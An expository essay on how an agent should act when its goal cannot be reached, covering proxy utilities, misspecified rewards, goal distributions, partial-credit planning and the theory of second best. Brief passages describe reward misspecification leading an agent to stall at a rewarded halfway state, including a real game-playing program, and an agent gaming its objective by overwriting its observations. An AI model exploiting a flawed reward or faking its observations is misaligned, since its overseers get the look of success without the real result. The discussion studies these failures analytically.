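In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y matter equally, so true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and the agent can reach any state in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. It does best with about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If it counts only happiness, it ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers true utility if the agent started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but raises it slightly if the agent started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

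Neth proposes two conditions that separate these cases:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state has some omitted feature above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state, though it may still improve on the starting point.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its lowest level, and every reachable state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the agent worse off than doing nothing.

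The example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but it satisfies Actual Balance only when the agent starts with 3 of each. An alchemist in good health who would rather stay healthy and poor than be rich and dying also satisfies Actual Balance, and should not translate the goal of obtaining the stone into the goal of obtaining gold alone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had suggested another condition, which Neth rejects for two reasons. It predicts harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value, such as all-or-nothing utility.

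Leaving out a feature can also be harmless. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, and the agent has five units to divide between x and y. It should put all five into y, and a proxy that counts only y leads to the same choice.

Neth's results describe where the agent ends up but not how fast it gets there, so following a proxy may do good for a long time before it makes things worse. Neth suggests following the proxy until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. The agent has to notice the decline, which is difficult if it can't measure what it left out. It could also help to improve the proxy before starting. In the example, ignoring beauty leaves the agent about 2.4 units below the best state, so finding out how to value beauty is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than that.

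### A small error with a large effect

A translation can also include every state but assign one of them a slightly wrong value. In the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives an example in which such an error leads to the worst possible behaviour.

The agent moves among three states and collects a reward at each step. It spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and attempts to leave rarely succeed. When an attempt does succeed, the agent reaches a halfway state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or continue to the goal, which has a large reward M. From the goal, it returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to stay at the halfway state, for an average reward of −1 per step.

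Suppose M is 100 and one attempt in a thousand to leave the common state succeeds. A full circuit takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99, or about 0.1 per step. Suppose a designer then gives the halfway state a reward of +1 because it is on the way to the goal. Staying there now earns 1 per step, while moving on earns about 0.1, so the agent stays forever. The designer's error of 2, on a scale where the goal is worth 100, led to the worst available policy.

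Van Roy traces the error to treating a means as an end. The halfway state is valuable only because it leads to the goal, but the designer rewarded it as if it were valuable in itself.

A similar error affected a real program. Researchers trained it to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* by asking people to choose between short clips of play. A player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the program went to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy's explanation is that people's choices reflected the progress they expected as well as the rewards in the clips.

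### Translations that are accurate everywhere

One reply to these examples is that they involve the wrong kind of inaccuracy. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a dialogue about teaching machines from human ratings. One speaker argues that an approximate utility function is safe if it is approximately right everywhere, and that trouble comes from one that is close in most places and far off in others. The other speaker is not convinced, and recalls trying at age 20 to read as many pages a day as possible, which led to lighter and lighter books. The page count seemed to that speaker to be an ordinary imperfect measure, with no unusual region where it broke down.

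A short calculation supports the first speaker. Suppose the translated utility of every outcome is within δ of its true utility. The expected utility of every action is then also within δ of its true value, because it is an average of those utilities. The agent may overrate the action it chooses by up to δ and underrate the best action by up to δ, so it loses at most 2δ in expected utility by choosing the wrong one. If all the gorge agent's figures were within 0.5 of the truth, it could lose at most 1 by choosing wrongly, a tenth of the difference between home and the far bank.

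The page count fails this test. It may have been a fair guide among the books the reader used to choose, but it greatly overstated the value of light books to that reader. Neth's measure of happiness also fails. Adding 3 to it makes it exactly right when the agent has 3 of each feature, but 3 units too high when the agent has traded all its beauty for happiness.

The same calculation doesn't rule out even the worst policy in Van Roy's example, although only one reward is wrong, and by only 2 out of 100. The agent can collect that reward at every step, and by this calculation the error could lead to a loss of up to 4 per step, while the best and worst policies differ by only about 1.1 per step. A translation is safe only if its errors are small compared with the differences between the agent's plans, however small they are compared with the value of the goal.

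The first speaker also allows larger errors in states that have very low utility on both the true and the approximate scale, depending on the agent's circumstances. If a translation valued the ledge at −20 instead of −5, an agent choosing between the ledge and home would still leave its cargo at home. But it would be too cautious about bridges, crossing only if the chance of the bridge holding was above 2/3, when it should cross at any chance above 1/3.

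An agent can check its translation for accuracy only on states that appear on both maps, because it has never assigned a value to states that appear only on the new one, such as the extra square in the corridor. The agent at the sea cliff valued the ledge at −5 before it corrected its map, and it learned nothing new about the ledge when it discovered that there is no far bank. It should therefore reject a translation that raises the ledge's value to 3.85.

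## The view that the agent should get as close to the goal as it can

An agent that can neither reach its goal nor translate it may still be able to approach it. A toolmaker who wants a perfectly flat steel plate will never have one, because steel is made of atoms and its surface is always uneven at some scale. Most toolmakers would still care about flatness and grind away whatever differs most from a perfect plate. On this view, any agent with a goal it cannot reach should likewise choose the action that brings it closest to that goal.

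The toolmaker can measure closeness in thousandths of a millimetre. Most goals don't come with a measure like this, so someone has to supply one, and versions of the view differ mainly in where that measure comes from.

### Ideals as guides

Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, begin with a case where the view looks right. Someone wants to quit drinking, and experts recommend attending Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, avoiding alcoholic friends and getting rid of a whisky collection. The nearest meeting is too far away to attend. It seems sensible to take the other two steps, since that comes as close as possible to the recommended plan.

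*Are Impossible Goals Rational?* (Cíntora 2006) argues that a valuable but impossible goal can be rational if there is no known limit to how close people can get to it. The flat plate meets this condition because someone may always build a better grinder. The gorge doesn't meet it because the agent knows how far its cargo can go, and neither does the sea cliff, where there is nothing to approach. Cíntora argues against the philosophers Larry Laudan and Robert Nozick, but borrows Nozick's idea of symbolic utility, the value an act has because of what it stands for. A toolmaker might value another hour of grinding as an expression of devotion to the craft, even if the plate is already flat enough for any use.

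Another argument for the view is that having a goal involves caring how close one comes to it. Suppose an apprentice claims to want a perfectly flat plate but learns that no plate is perfect. If the apprentice is then as happy with a bent plate as with one that is flat to a thousandth of a millimetre, we would doubt that the apprentice ever wanted a flat plate. If this argument is right, all-or-nothing utility does not describe anyone who has a goal.

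That is convincing for flatness, because a nearly flat plate serves most of the purposes of a flat one, but not for every goal. A gambler who needs $10,000 for an operation in the morning has no use for $9,000, because it won't buy any part of the operation. We wouldn't conclude that the gambler didn't want the $10,000. Indifference among failures is therefore evidence against having the goal only when the agent's reasons for the goal also apply, to some degree, to outcomes that fall short of it.

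### Goal-models

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks utility functions are the wrong way to describe such goals. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes that an intelligent agent has a *goal-model*, which is the same kind of thing as its world-model but represents how it wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate, partly because it is unclear what a world-model is.

The proposal draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do. Because beliefs and goals are the same kind of thing, one can ask how far apart they are and whether an action moves the agent towards its goal. Ngo claims that neither question makes sense for a utility function.

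Ngo's claim is right in the sense that a utility function provides no measure of closeness apart from itself. Differences in the gorge agent's utilities can be treated as distances, since home's utility is 10 below the far bank's and the ledge's is 15 below. But on that measure, getting closer to the goal just means getting more utility, so an agent that tried to get as close as it could would make the same choices as one that maximised utility.

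Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, and goal-models as local but deep. A utility function covers every possible world, but usually depends on a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. A goal-model is more detailed, like an architect's idea of how all the parts of a great cathedral should fit together. The architect may be unable to score how far a given cathedral falls short of the ideal, or to choose between gambles on different cathedrals. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions, because great artists refuse to compromise and keep moving in whichever direction seems to bring them closer to their vision.

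So even with a goal-model, the agent may know only which changes bring it closer to the goal, not how far away the goal is. That is enough while the work continues. But if the money runs out, the architect may have to choose between a finished nave with no tower and a finished tower with no nave, which requires comparing two incomplete cathedrals.

Ngo also compares such agents to a rocket locked onto a target. The rocket keeps checking and correcting its course without calculating how bad a miss would be in each direction. The researcher Abram Demski calls this control and distinguishes it from selection, which means comparing whole options before acting. Ngo thinks control works best near the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a school student who hopes to run one someday first has to select a plan that is likely to work. If the target is out of range, the rocket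 will keep correcting its course until its fuel runs out, then fall from wherever it is. Control explains why an agent might keep approaching a goal it can't reach, but doesn't give the agent a reason to prefer the place where it ends up.

One reader of *On Goal-Models* described a simple program that works without a utility function. It learns to predict what happens in recorded Atari games, including what the player does. To choose an action, it predicts what the player would do next in a game the player eventually wins, and does that. It plays decently but doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win. If winning were impossible, none of the recordings would contain a win for it to imitate.

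Another reader thought that goal-models would help most in an ontological crisis. A goal-model can include how the parts of a goal relate and why they matter, so an agent can use it to rebuild the goal when one part turns out not to exist. For example, an agent whose goal-model included the lamp three paces from the left-hand door would find the correct square in the longer corridor, where de Blanc's translation method gave the wrong one.

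### A goal as a probability distribution

Levine gives a more exact version of the idea for mathematicians. The agent has a *goal distribution* g, which assigns a probability to everything it might observe, with higher probabilities for what it would rather observe. For example, a creature's goal distribution might put nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. The creature would then find cold surprising and put on a coat.

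In the simplest version, the agent predicts a distribution P of outcomes for each action and picks the action whose P diverges least from g. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare models:

KL(P ‖ g) = Σ P(o) × log(P(o) / g(o))

The logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two:

KL(P ‖ g) = Σ P(o) × log P(o) − Σ P(o) × log g(o)

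The first sum is minus the entropy of P. Entropy, written H(P), measures how spread out the predictions are, and is zero when the outcome is certain. The second sum is the expected value of log g. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

E[log g] + H(P)

Millidge, Seth and Buckley derive this result in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) and contrast it with maximising E[log g] alone, which is expected utility with log g as the utility function. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) labels the two terms "expected preferences" and "curiosity".

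Suppose the gorge agent's g is 64/69 for the far bank, 4/69 for home and 1/69 for the ledge. The logarithms of these numbers have the same relative spacing as its utilities of 10, 0 and −5. Now suppose that nobody can cross the gorge. Besides its usual options, the agent could spin a wheel that sends the cargo to the ledge one time in five and otherwise leaves it at home. With natural logarithms, the results are:

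| Plan | E[log g] | H(P) | Divergence from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cargo at home | −2.85 | 0 | 2.85 |
| Spin the wheel | −3.13 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Try to cross at the bend (home 10%, ledge 90%) | −4.10 | 0.33 | 3.77 |
| Push the cargo onto the ledge | −4.23 | 0 | 4.23 |

Leaving the cargo at home is better than pushing it onto the ledge because g assigns home four times the probability it assigns the ledge. For the owner with transit insurance, we would swap those two probabilities, and the advice would reverse. The formula does not include the locations of the places, so moving the ledge to within a metre of the far bank would not change the result. Closeness to g is therefore different from closeness to the far bank, and anyone who writes down g has already ranked the outcomes that fall short of the goal.

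The far bank doesn't affect the comparison. If we remove it from g and scale up the other two probabilities to 4/5 and 1/5, every divergence falls by the same amount, so the plans keep their order. The method therefore also works at the sea cliff, for the same reason expected utility does.

### The preference for spreading outcomes

The wheel does better than a guaranteed return home, even though it sometimes puts the cargo on a ledge that the agent considers worse. This is because the divergence is lowest when the probabilities of the reachable outcomes are proportional to g, here four to one. An agent that maximised E[log g] would leave the cargo at home.

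Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number also changes how much the agent gambles here, whereas in expected utility theory it changes no decisions. If the steps in log g were 10 and 5, the ideal wheel would send the cargo to the ledge about once in 149 spins instead of once in five. Millidge and colleagues point out that the two methods agree more closely as g favours one outcome more sharply over the others.

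They illustrate the contrast with a goal distribution that has two humps, centred on 1 and 4. A program that maximised E[log g] concentrated its predicted outcomes in a narrow spike at the higher hump. One that minimised the divergence reproduced both humps almost exactly.

Millidge and colleagues also use the divergence to explain an oddity in human choices. If one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the second about one time in ten. Always choosing the first would pay off 90 per cent of the time, while this mix pays off 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. They suggest that the habit is not simply irrational, because the extra exploration might make up for the loss in a complex or changing environment.

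Their defence depends on the agent learning something useful. An agent that walks upstream could find a sound bridge, whereas one that uses the wheel learns only the wheel's result.

Levine's full formula doesn't remove the problem. It scores an action by the expected value of −log g, minus the information the agent expects from its next observation about the hidden state of the world. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) shows that this score, the expected free energy, equals the divergence from g plus ambiguity, which is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe when the hidden state is known. In the test environment of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), reducing ambiguity draws the agent to places with food, where it can best resolve its uncertainty.

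If the gorge agent can see clearly where its cargo is, the ambiguity is zero, but the agent will still spin the wheel. The formula counts learning where the cargo landed as a gain, even though the agent itself created the uncertainty about where it would land. An agent that maximises expected utility would value the information only if it could lead to a better decision.

Levine's g also covers only observations, not the states behind them. An agent with a delusion box could therefore bring its predictions close to g by overwriting its observations. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* also gives a version that compares predicted states with preferred states, which better suits an agent that wants its cargo to get across, not just to see it there.

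The agent could also reduce the divergence by changing g. If it decided that home was all it had ever wanted, leaving the cargo there would have a divergence of zero. To rule out such sour grapes, g has to stay fixed while the agent chooses. Levine makes the related point that an agent that uses its own predictions as its goal would avoid surprise by seeking out the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark and quiet room.

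### When g is zero everywhere within reach

A seemingly natural way to write "reach G" is to set g to 1 on the far bank and 0 everywhere else. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if nobody can cross the gorge, every plan has an infinite divergence from g and all plans tie. The agent then has no more reason to leave the cargo at home than to push it onto the ledge.

All-or-nothing utility produces the same tie, but this g also fails when the goal is within reach. If the bridge at the bend has a 95 per cent chance of holding, crossing still carries a 5 per cent chance of the ledge, where g is zero. Its divergence is then also infinite, so crossing ties with pushing the cargo off the edge. An agent with all-or-nothing utility would take the action with the best chance of success.

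To avoid this, g must be positive for every outcome that might occur. As Levine notes, any bounded utility function equals log g for some g, up to an added constant. If we convert all-or-nothing utility this way, the far bank gets a probability of about 0.58, and home and the ledge get about 0.21 each. Once the far bank is out of reach, the two remaining outcomes have the same log g, so the plans differ only in their entropy term. The agent should then toss a fair coin to decide whether to push its cargo onto the ledge. To do better, it needs a g that ranks home above the ledge, and the instruction "reach G" doesn't provide one.

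### Scoring partial success

Designers of planning programs usually get such a ranking by asking the person who sets the goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, looked at 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 counted any plan that reached the goal as a success and all others as equal failures. They had shown earlier that maximising the chance of reaching a goal is guaranteed to maximise expected utility only if the utility function has just two values, one for success and one for failure.

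Many requests do not fit that pattern. Someone who asks for three library books probably wants the other two if one is out on loan. Haddawy and Hanks therefore give each goal its own utility function, which can award partial credit, and add another for resources such as fuel and money. In the simplest case, they combine these as a weighted sum:

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kᵣUᵣ

The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which the person would trade one goal for another, or for fuel.

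In the worked example, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse. A delivery is worth most in the first minute after a set time, and its value falls steadily to nothing over the next 40 minutes. To find out what smaller deliveries are worth, the designer asks the owner how many tons for certain would be as good as an even chance of four tons or none. The owner answers two, and also considers one ton for certain as good as an even chance of two tons or none. Each ton is therefore worth the same, and a ton that arrives in minute i adds (41 − i)/82 to the utility.

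The planner then compares two plans:

| Plan | Chance | Tons in minute 1 | Tons in minute 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 39.5/41 |
| A | 50% | 2 | 0 | 40/41 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 2 | 39/41 |
| B | 40% | 2 | 0 | 40/41 |

Plan A has an expected utility of 39.75/41, or about 0.970, and plan B has 39.4/41, or about 0.961, so the planner should choose A. Both plans deliver only two of the four tons. A planner with all-or-nothing utility would give both a score of 0 and have no reason to choose the one that is more likely to be early. (These scores are close to 1 because Haddawy and Hanks set 1 as the value of delivering the four tons evenly over the 40 minutes, and early deliveries are worth more.)

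The plans get partial credit only because of the owner's answers. An owner who had promised the tomatoes to a factory that takes only full loads would not trade the even chance for anything less than four tons. With that owner's utilities, both plans would score 0, even though the stated goal is the same.

Goals with several parts show the same thing. If the goal is to have a block on top of a red object, Haddawy and Hanks might give 1 for success, 0.7 for putting the block on an object of another colour and 0 for not putting it on anything. But if the goal is to have a truck both loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., they give 0 unless both are done. Both goals have two parts, but counting the finished parts would give half marks to a loaded truck with an empty tank, so the designer also needs to know what the truck is for.

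Partial credit also helps a program search for plans. DRIPS, a program that Haddawy and Hanks describe, starts with rough plans and calculates the range of expected utility that each could have once the program fills in the details. It discards a plan as soon as the top of its range falls below the bottom of another plan's range. With all-or-nothing utility and an unrealisable goal, every plan would score 0 and the program could never discard any of them.

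In *Towards a Motivation-Based Approach for Evaluating Goals* (Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno, 2003), the *worth* of a state depends on how close it is to the goal state and how intense the agent's motivation is at the time. A state that falls short of the goal can therefore still have some worth. Motivations, such as hunger or a dislike of mess, range in intensity from 0 to 1 and change with the situation. For example, an agent's urge to tidy its room might grow with the number of books lying around.

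Munroe and colleagues leave the exact formula open, but suppose that worth is closeness multiplied by intensity. An agent could clear three quarters of the books or eat half a meal. If its urge to tidy has an intensity of 0.4 and its hunger 0.9, tidying is worth 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 and eating is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it should eat. Intensity helps the agent choose between goals, but it doesn't change how failures to reach a single goal rank, because it multiplies every state's closeness by the same number. If the gorge agent measured closeness in metres, it would find the ledge worth more than home, however strongly it wanted the cargo across.

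The method therefore depends on a good distance measure. Haddawy and Hanks avoid needing one by asking people for their preferences directly, but this takes many questions, and people may not know the answers. They often don't when the goal is an ideal society.

### Approximating an ideal society

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether a society that can't become perfectly just should try to resemble one that is. Many reject the idea because of the *problem of second best*, which is that the best available option may not be the one that most resembles the ideal. In *Is Approximation of an Ideal Defensible?* (*Res Publica*, 2024), Oba argues that these critics have overstated the problem and that approximating the ideal is a good default policy.

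Oba distinguishes four claims that the critics might be making: that approximation never leads to the best available result, usually doesn't, occasionally doesn't, or merely isn't certain to. The last claim is true, but the mere possibility of failure gives policymakers no practical reason to change course. Oba argues that even the claim about occasional failure requires the critics to show that such failures happen reasonably often and are hard to avoid. Their examples show neither, because people could avoid most of the failures if they understood why they valued the ideal and treated its interacting parts as a single unit. Haddawy and Hanks give similar advice when they treat loading and fuelling the truck as one goal.

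Oba recommends *sophisticated approximation*, in which a society moves towards its ideal through a series of reforms, chooses carefully which features to compare, and uses what it learns to improve the process. If it expects a step to go badly, it can do something else for the time being. Suppose Americans agreed that their ideal was German co-determination, a system that gives workers a say in running companies, but had no prospect of copying it fully. They should pay attention to the bargaining power of workers, but they can ignore the German language and probably German punctuality too.

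Oba supposes that a system's resemblance to the ideal, measured by the right features, correlates at about 0.7 with how desirable the system is. Individual reforms might then make things worse, but a long series of them should bring a significant improvement. At that correlation, if both quantities followed bell curves, the closer of two randomly chosen systems would also be the better one about 75 per cent of the time.

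Approximation may also make the ideal easier to reach. Suppose a society thinks a universal basic income would be best, a German-style welfare state second best and a negative income tax worst. The negative income tax might still be the easiest system to turn into a basic income, because their structures are similar. A society with a German-style system might therefore accept a temporary loss by switching to a negative income tax. Approximation may also teach people more about their ideal, because the system they adopt shares more of its features.

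Some critics would rather evaluate the available options afresh each time and choose the most desirable. Oba replies that this takes more effort, because it doesn't indicate which options to consider first. It could also lead a government to introduce a policy and then abolish it, or leave a society stuck with a system that no small change would improve, even though a much better one exists. Another proposal is to choose policies that leave good options open for the future. Oba regards this as approximation over a longer period.

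Oba's standard of success is too low because it ignores the size of gains and losses. To answer the worry that policymakers can't judge resemblance well enough, Oba argues that the correlations only have to beat coin-tossing. But if six reforms in ten each improve matters by 1 unit and the other four each make them worse by 3, the ten together produce a net loss of 6 units, even though most of them help. The correlation also has to hold among the systems the society can actually choose, and a figure for all possible systems might not apply to those few.

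The argument is also weaker for goals that can never be reached. Moving closer can make an ideal more feasible only if someone might eventually achieve it, and learning about the ideal is most useful to people who could still build it. At the gorge with no crossing, neither benefit is available, so the case for moving closer depends on whether closer outcomes are better in themselves. The gorge agent can judge that without a correlation, because it already knows it prefers home to the ledge. Oba's argument is much stronger for a society that can't yet rank its options and may one day be able to achieve its ideal.

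## The objection that being closer need not be better

The gorge agent would rather have its cargo at home than on the ledge, even though the ledge is halfway to the far bank. If it got as close to its goal as it could, it would get the outcome it likes least. This preference makes sense because cargo on a ledge is hard to guard, harder to recover and impossible to sell.

### What the axioms allow

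A utility function is *monotonic in progress* if it never falls as the agent moves closer to the goal. The objection to approximation is that the usual axioms of rational choice don't require utility to behave this way. If we assign any numbers to a list of outcomes and rank gambles by expected utility, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that these preferences meet its four conditions. We can therefore describe, for any measure of closeness, a rational agent whose utility falls with every step towards its goal except the last.

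One of the conditions, continuity, concerns probabilities. It requires that home be exactly as good as some gamble between the far bank and the ledge. Its name may suggest that two spots a metre apart must have similar utilities, but the condition doesn't require this.

The advice to get as close as possible to an unreachable goal assumes that the agent values closer outcomes more, which is false of some sensible agents. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest prefers red wine to white, but prefers either to a mixture of the two. Suppose a glass of red is worth 10 to the guest, a glass of white 6 and a half-and-half mixture 1. If only half a glass of red is left, the host should serve white, even though the mixture contains more red.

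### Half of the best plan

Doing part of a plan can also be worse than doing none of it. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the next best is that he declines and someone less qualified writes it. But if he accepts, he will never get round to writing it, which is the worst outcome.

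Accepting is half of Procrastinate's best plan, which is to accept and then write, but it can still be worse than declining. If we value accepting and writing at 10, declining at 6, and accepting without writing at 0, he should decline if he is certain not to write. If the chance that he would write is p, accepting is worth 10p, so he should accept only if p is above 0.6.

Procrastinate could write the review, so his goal is achievable, unlike crossing the gorge. His case is famous because of a different question, whether a person's obligations depend on what they would freely do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the long debate over it. Actualists think obligations do depend on this, while possibilists think that only what the person could do matters and conclude that Procrastinate ought to accept.

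Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism, which has the awkward result that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write, though he can't do both. They answer, in a passage reprinted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have no duty to say no.

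The debate has little bearing on whether an agent should approximate a goal it cannot reach. Possibilists say Procrastinate should accept because accepting is a step towards writing the review, not because it is the nearest thing to writing it. Neither side thinks that accepting and then writing nothing is a good substitute for the review.

Daoust gives a similar case in *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*. Ideally, a grandson would phone his grandmother to say he is coming on Sunday, and then come. If he is not going to visit, he shouldn't phone to say that he will, even though the call would match one more feature of the ideal.

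### Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem

Critics of approximation often cite a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Economists already knew that perfectly competitive markets would, under strict assumptions, be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain unless someone else lost. Real markets never meet those assumptions, and Lipsey and Lancaster showed that governments should not necessarily respond by getting as close to perfect competition as they can.

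Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, explains the theorem with an economy that produces apples, bananas and coconuts. Apples sell for $3 a pound and bananas for $1, and each price equals the cost of producing one more pound. Buyers are willing to swap one pound of apples for three of bananas, and producers can switch between the two at the same rate, so nobody would gain from a different mix.

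A monopoly, however, sells coconuts for $3 each, although producing another one costs only $1.50. Buyers therefore treat a coconut as worth a pound of apples, while the resources that produce a pound of apples could produce two coconuts. The monopoly keeps coconut production too low.

The government should not necessarily protect even the efficient balance between apples and bananas. If people put off by the price of coconuts buy bananas instead, a tax on bananas might send some of them back to coconuts. The tax would upset the balance between apples and bananas, but it could reduce the damage from people buying too few coconuts.

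The general argument starts with a quantity F(x₁, …, xₙ) that we want to maximise and a limit on resources, G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the best point, the *first-order conditions* hold:

Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every i

Here Fᵢ is the extra value from a little more of xᵢ, Gᵢ is the extra resources it takes, and λ is the same number for every variable. If one variable gave more value for its resources than another, we could do better by shifting resources to it. Dividing the condition for xᵢ by the condition for xₙ removes λ:

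Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

The left side is the rate at which we are willing to swap the two goods, and the right side is the rate at which we actually can. For apples and bananas, both are 3.

Now suppose that something, such as a monopoly, keeps goods 1 and n out of balance, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. This is a second constraint, and the conditions for the best point become

Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ

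where β and μ are constants and Hᵢ measures how a little more of xᵢ would affect the imbalance. This new term usually differs from good to good. When we divide one condition by another, it no longer cancels, and the old ratios fail even for goods that the monopoly doesn't sell.

Lipsey and Lancaster summed up their theorem by writing that if one condition fails, we can reach the best remaining situation only by departing from all the other conditions. Wiens points out that they proved only the weaker claim that the best remaining situation does not *necessarily* meet the other conditions. We also can't tell in advance whether meeting one more of them would make things better or worse.

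The name "second best" is misleading too. It refers to the best situation that the new constraint allows, which might rank far below second among all the situations we can imagine.

### A platform with a jammed winch

Two variables are enough to show how closeness can mislead. Suppose an agent is raising its cargo on a platform with a winch at each end. The left end is at height x and the right end at height y, and the agent wants both to be one metre up. Its utility function is

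u(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² − 3(x − y)²

The first two terms penalise each end for being at the wrong height, and the third penalises tilt, which could tip the cargo off. The best point is (1, 1), where u is 0. The first-order conditions are

−2(x − 1) − 6(x − y) = 0 and −2(y − 1) + 6(x − y) = 0

and they both hold only at that point.

Then the left winch jams at x = 0. The agent can still raise the right end, and its utility is now −1 − (y − 1)² − 3y². Setting the rate of change to zero gives 2 − 8y = 0, so the best height is y = 0.25.

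| Height of right end | Distance from (1, 1) | Penalty for height | Penalty for tilt | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.19 | −1.75 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Raising the right end all the way keeps the one part of the ideal that is still available and brings the platform as close to (1, 1) as it can get. But it is also the worst choice of height between the ground and one metre. Leaving the platform on the ground halves the total penalty, even though that is the height in this range furthest from the ideal.

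The result depends on how much tilt matters. If we replace the 3 with a number c, the best height is 1/(1 + c). When c is 0, the ends don't interact, and the agent should raise the right end to a full metre. When c is above 1, a full metre is worse than the ground. For any positive c, the best height is below a full metre, but the loss from choosing a full metre is c²/(1 + c), which is small when c is small. When c is 0.1, the agent would lose about 0.009 by raising the right end to one metre instead of 0.91.

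The platform is not strictly an example of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. As Daoust notes, the theorem needs at least three variables, because two variables have only one ratio between them, and once that ratio fails, no other remains to consider. The jam also fixes a level rather than a ratio. The first-order condition for y still holds after the winch jams, but it now gives 0.25 instead of 1, so the agent should keep following the condition even though this means giving up the ideal height.

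### From markets to values

Political philosophers used to treat the theorem as a warning about institutions and policies. They held that a government that can't copy an ideal set of institutions should not assume that a partial copy would be best, but that the theorem doesn't affect the values behind those institutions. Wiens argues that the warning can also apply to principles about values, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what F and G stand for.

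In Wiens's model, the value of a society is the product of its freedom, equality and security, and no society can have all three in full. Analysing the best society yields two kinds of principle. A *level principle* specifies how much of one value to aim for, and a *ratio principle* specifies the balance between two of them. Wiens concludes that a society that has to violate one ratio principle should not necessarily obey the others.

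The worked example behind this conclusion has a flaw. Wiens sets the limit at f + e²s² = 1, and the ideal balance between freedom and security and the ideal balance between freedom and equality then both reduce to f = 2e²s². A society that violates one of these principles can't obey the other, so the example doesn't show whether it should obey the other when it can.

A simpler limit avoids the problem. Suppose a society has three units of effort to divide, so that f + e + s = 3. Ideally, it puts one unit into each, for a value of 1. But its politics always produce twice as much security as freedom. If it keeps equality level with security, as in the ideal, then f = 0.6 and e = s = 1.2, for a value of 0.864. It does better with f = 0.67, e = 1 and s = 1.33, for a value of 0.889, even though no two of the three are then equal.

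If there were a fourth value, such as welfare, and a fourth unit of effort, the best division would keep welfare and equality in their ideal balance, because neither affects the imbalance between freedom and security. Economists call this property separability, and they expect it to be rare in an economy with thousands of products, where the price of one affects the demand for many others.

Wiens also shows that other obstacles have less surprising effects. If something limits equality to 0.6 in the simpler model, the society should split the remaining effort evenly, putting 1.2 units each into freedom and security. If equality and security each come to require twice as much effort, it should halve both and leave freedom at 1.

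Many philosophers have applied the theorem more widely than this. John Rawls, for example, worked out his principles of justice by assuming a society closed to its neighbours, whose members have a sense of justice. Critics have argued that the theorem gives us reason to doubt his principles because real societies don't meet these assumptions. In *Assessing Ideal Theories*, Wiens replies that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem concerns the conditions that describe the best state, not the background assumptions, so it applies only if one of Rawls's principles is not satisfied. If a society will never fully protect equal liberties, for example, we should not assume that Rawls's principle about economic inequality is still the right one to follow.

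### The fallacy of approximation

The theorem applies only to smooth functions of quantities that vary continuously, which excludes many everyday choices, such as the colour of a car or whether a professor accepts an invitation. The philosopher David Estlund therefore describes the mistake without using the theorem, and calls it the "fallacy of approximation" in *Utopophobia* (2019).

Estlund describes a principle he calls Superset, which says that if a set of conditions is valuable as a whole, satisfying one more of them while keeping those already satisfied is always better. Superset is false, and the fallacy is to rank situations by relying on it. One of Estlund's examples, as Hammerton and Patra adapt it, involves a pill for a dangerous heart condition and another that relieves the first pill's debilitating side effects. A patient should take both, but if one is out of stock, taking the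 other alone may be a bad idea. If the patient instead needs an ointment for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes, using one is better than using neither.

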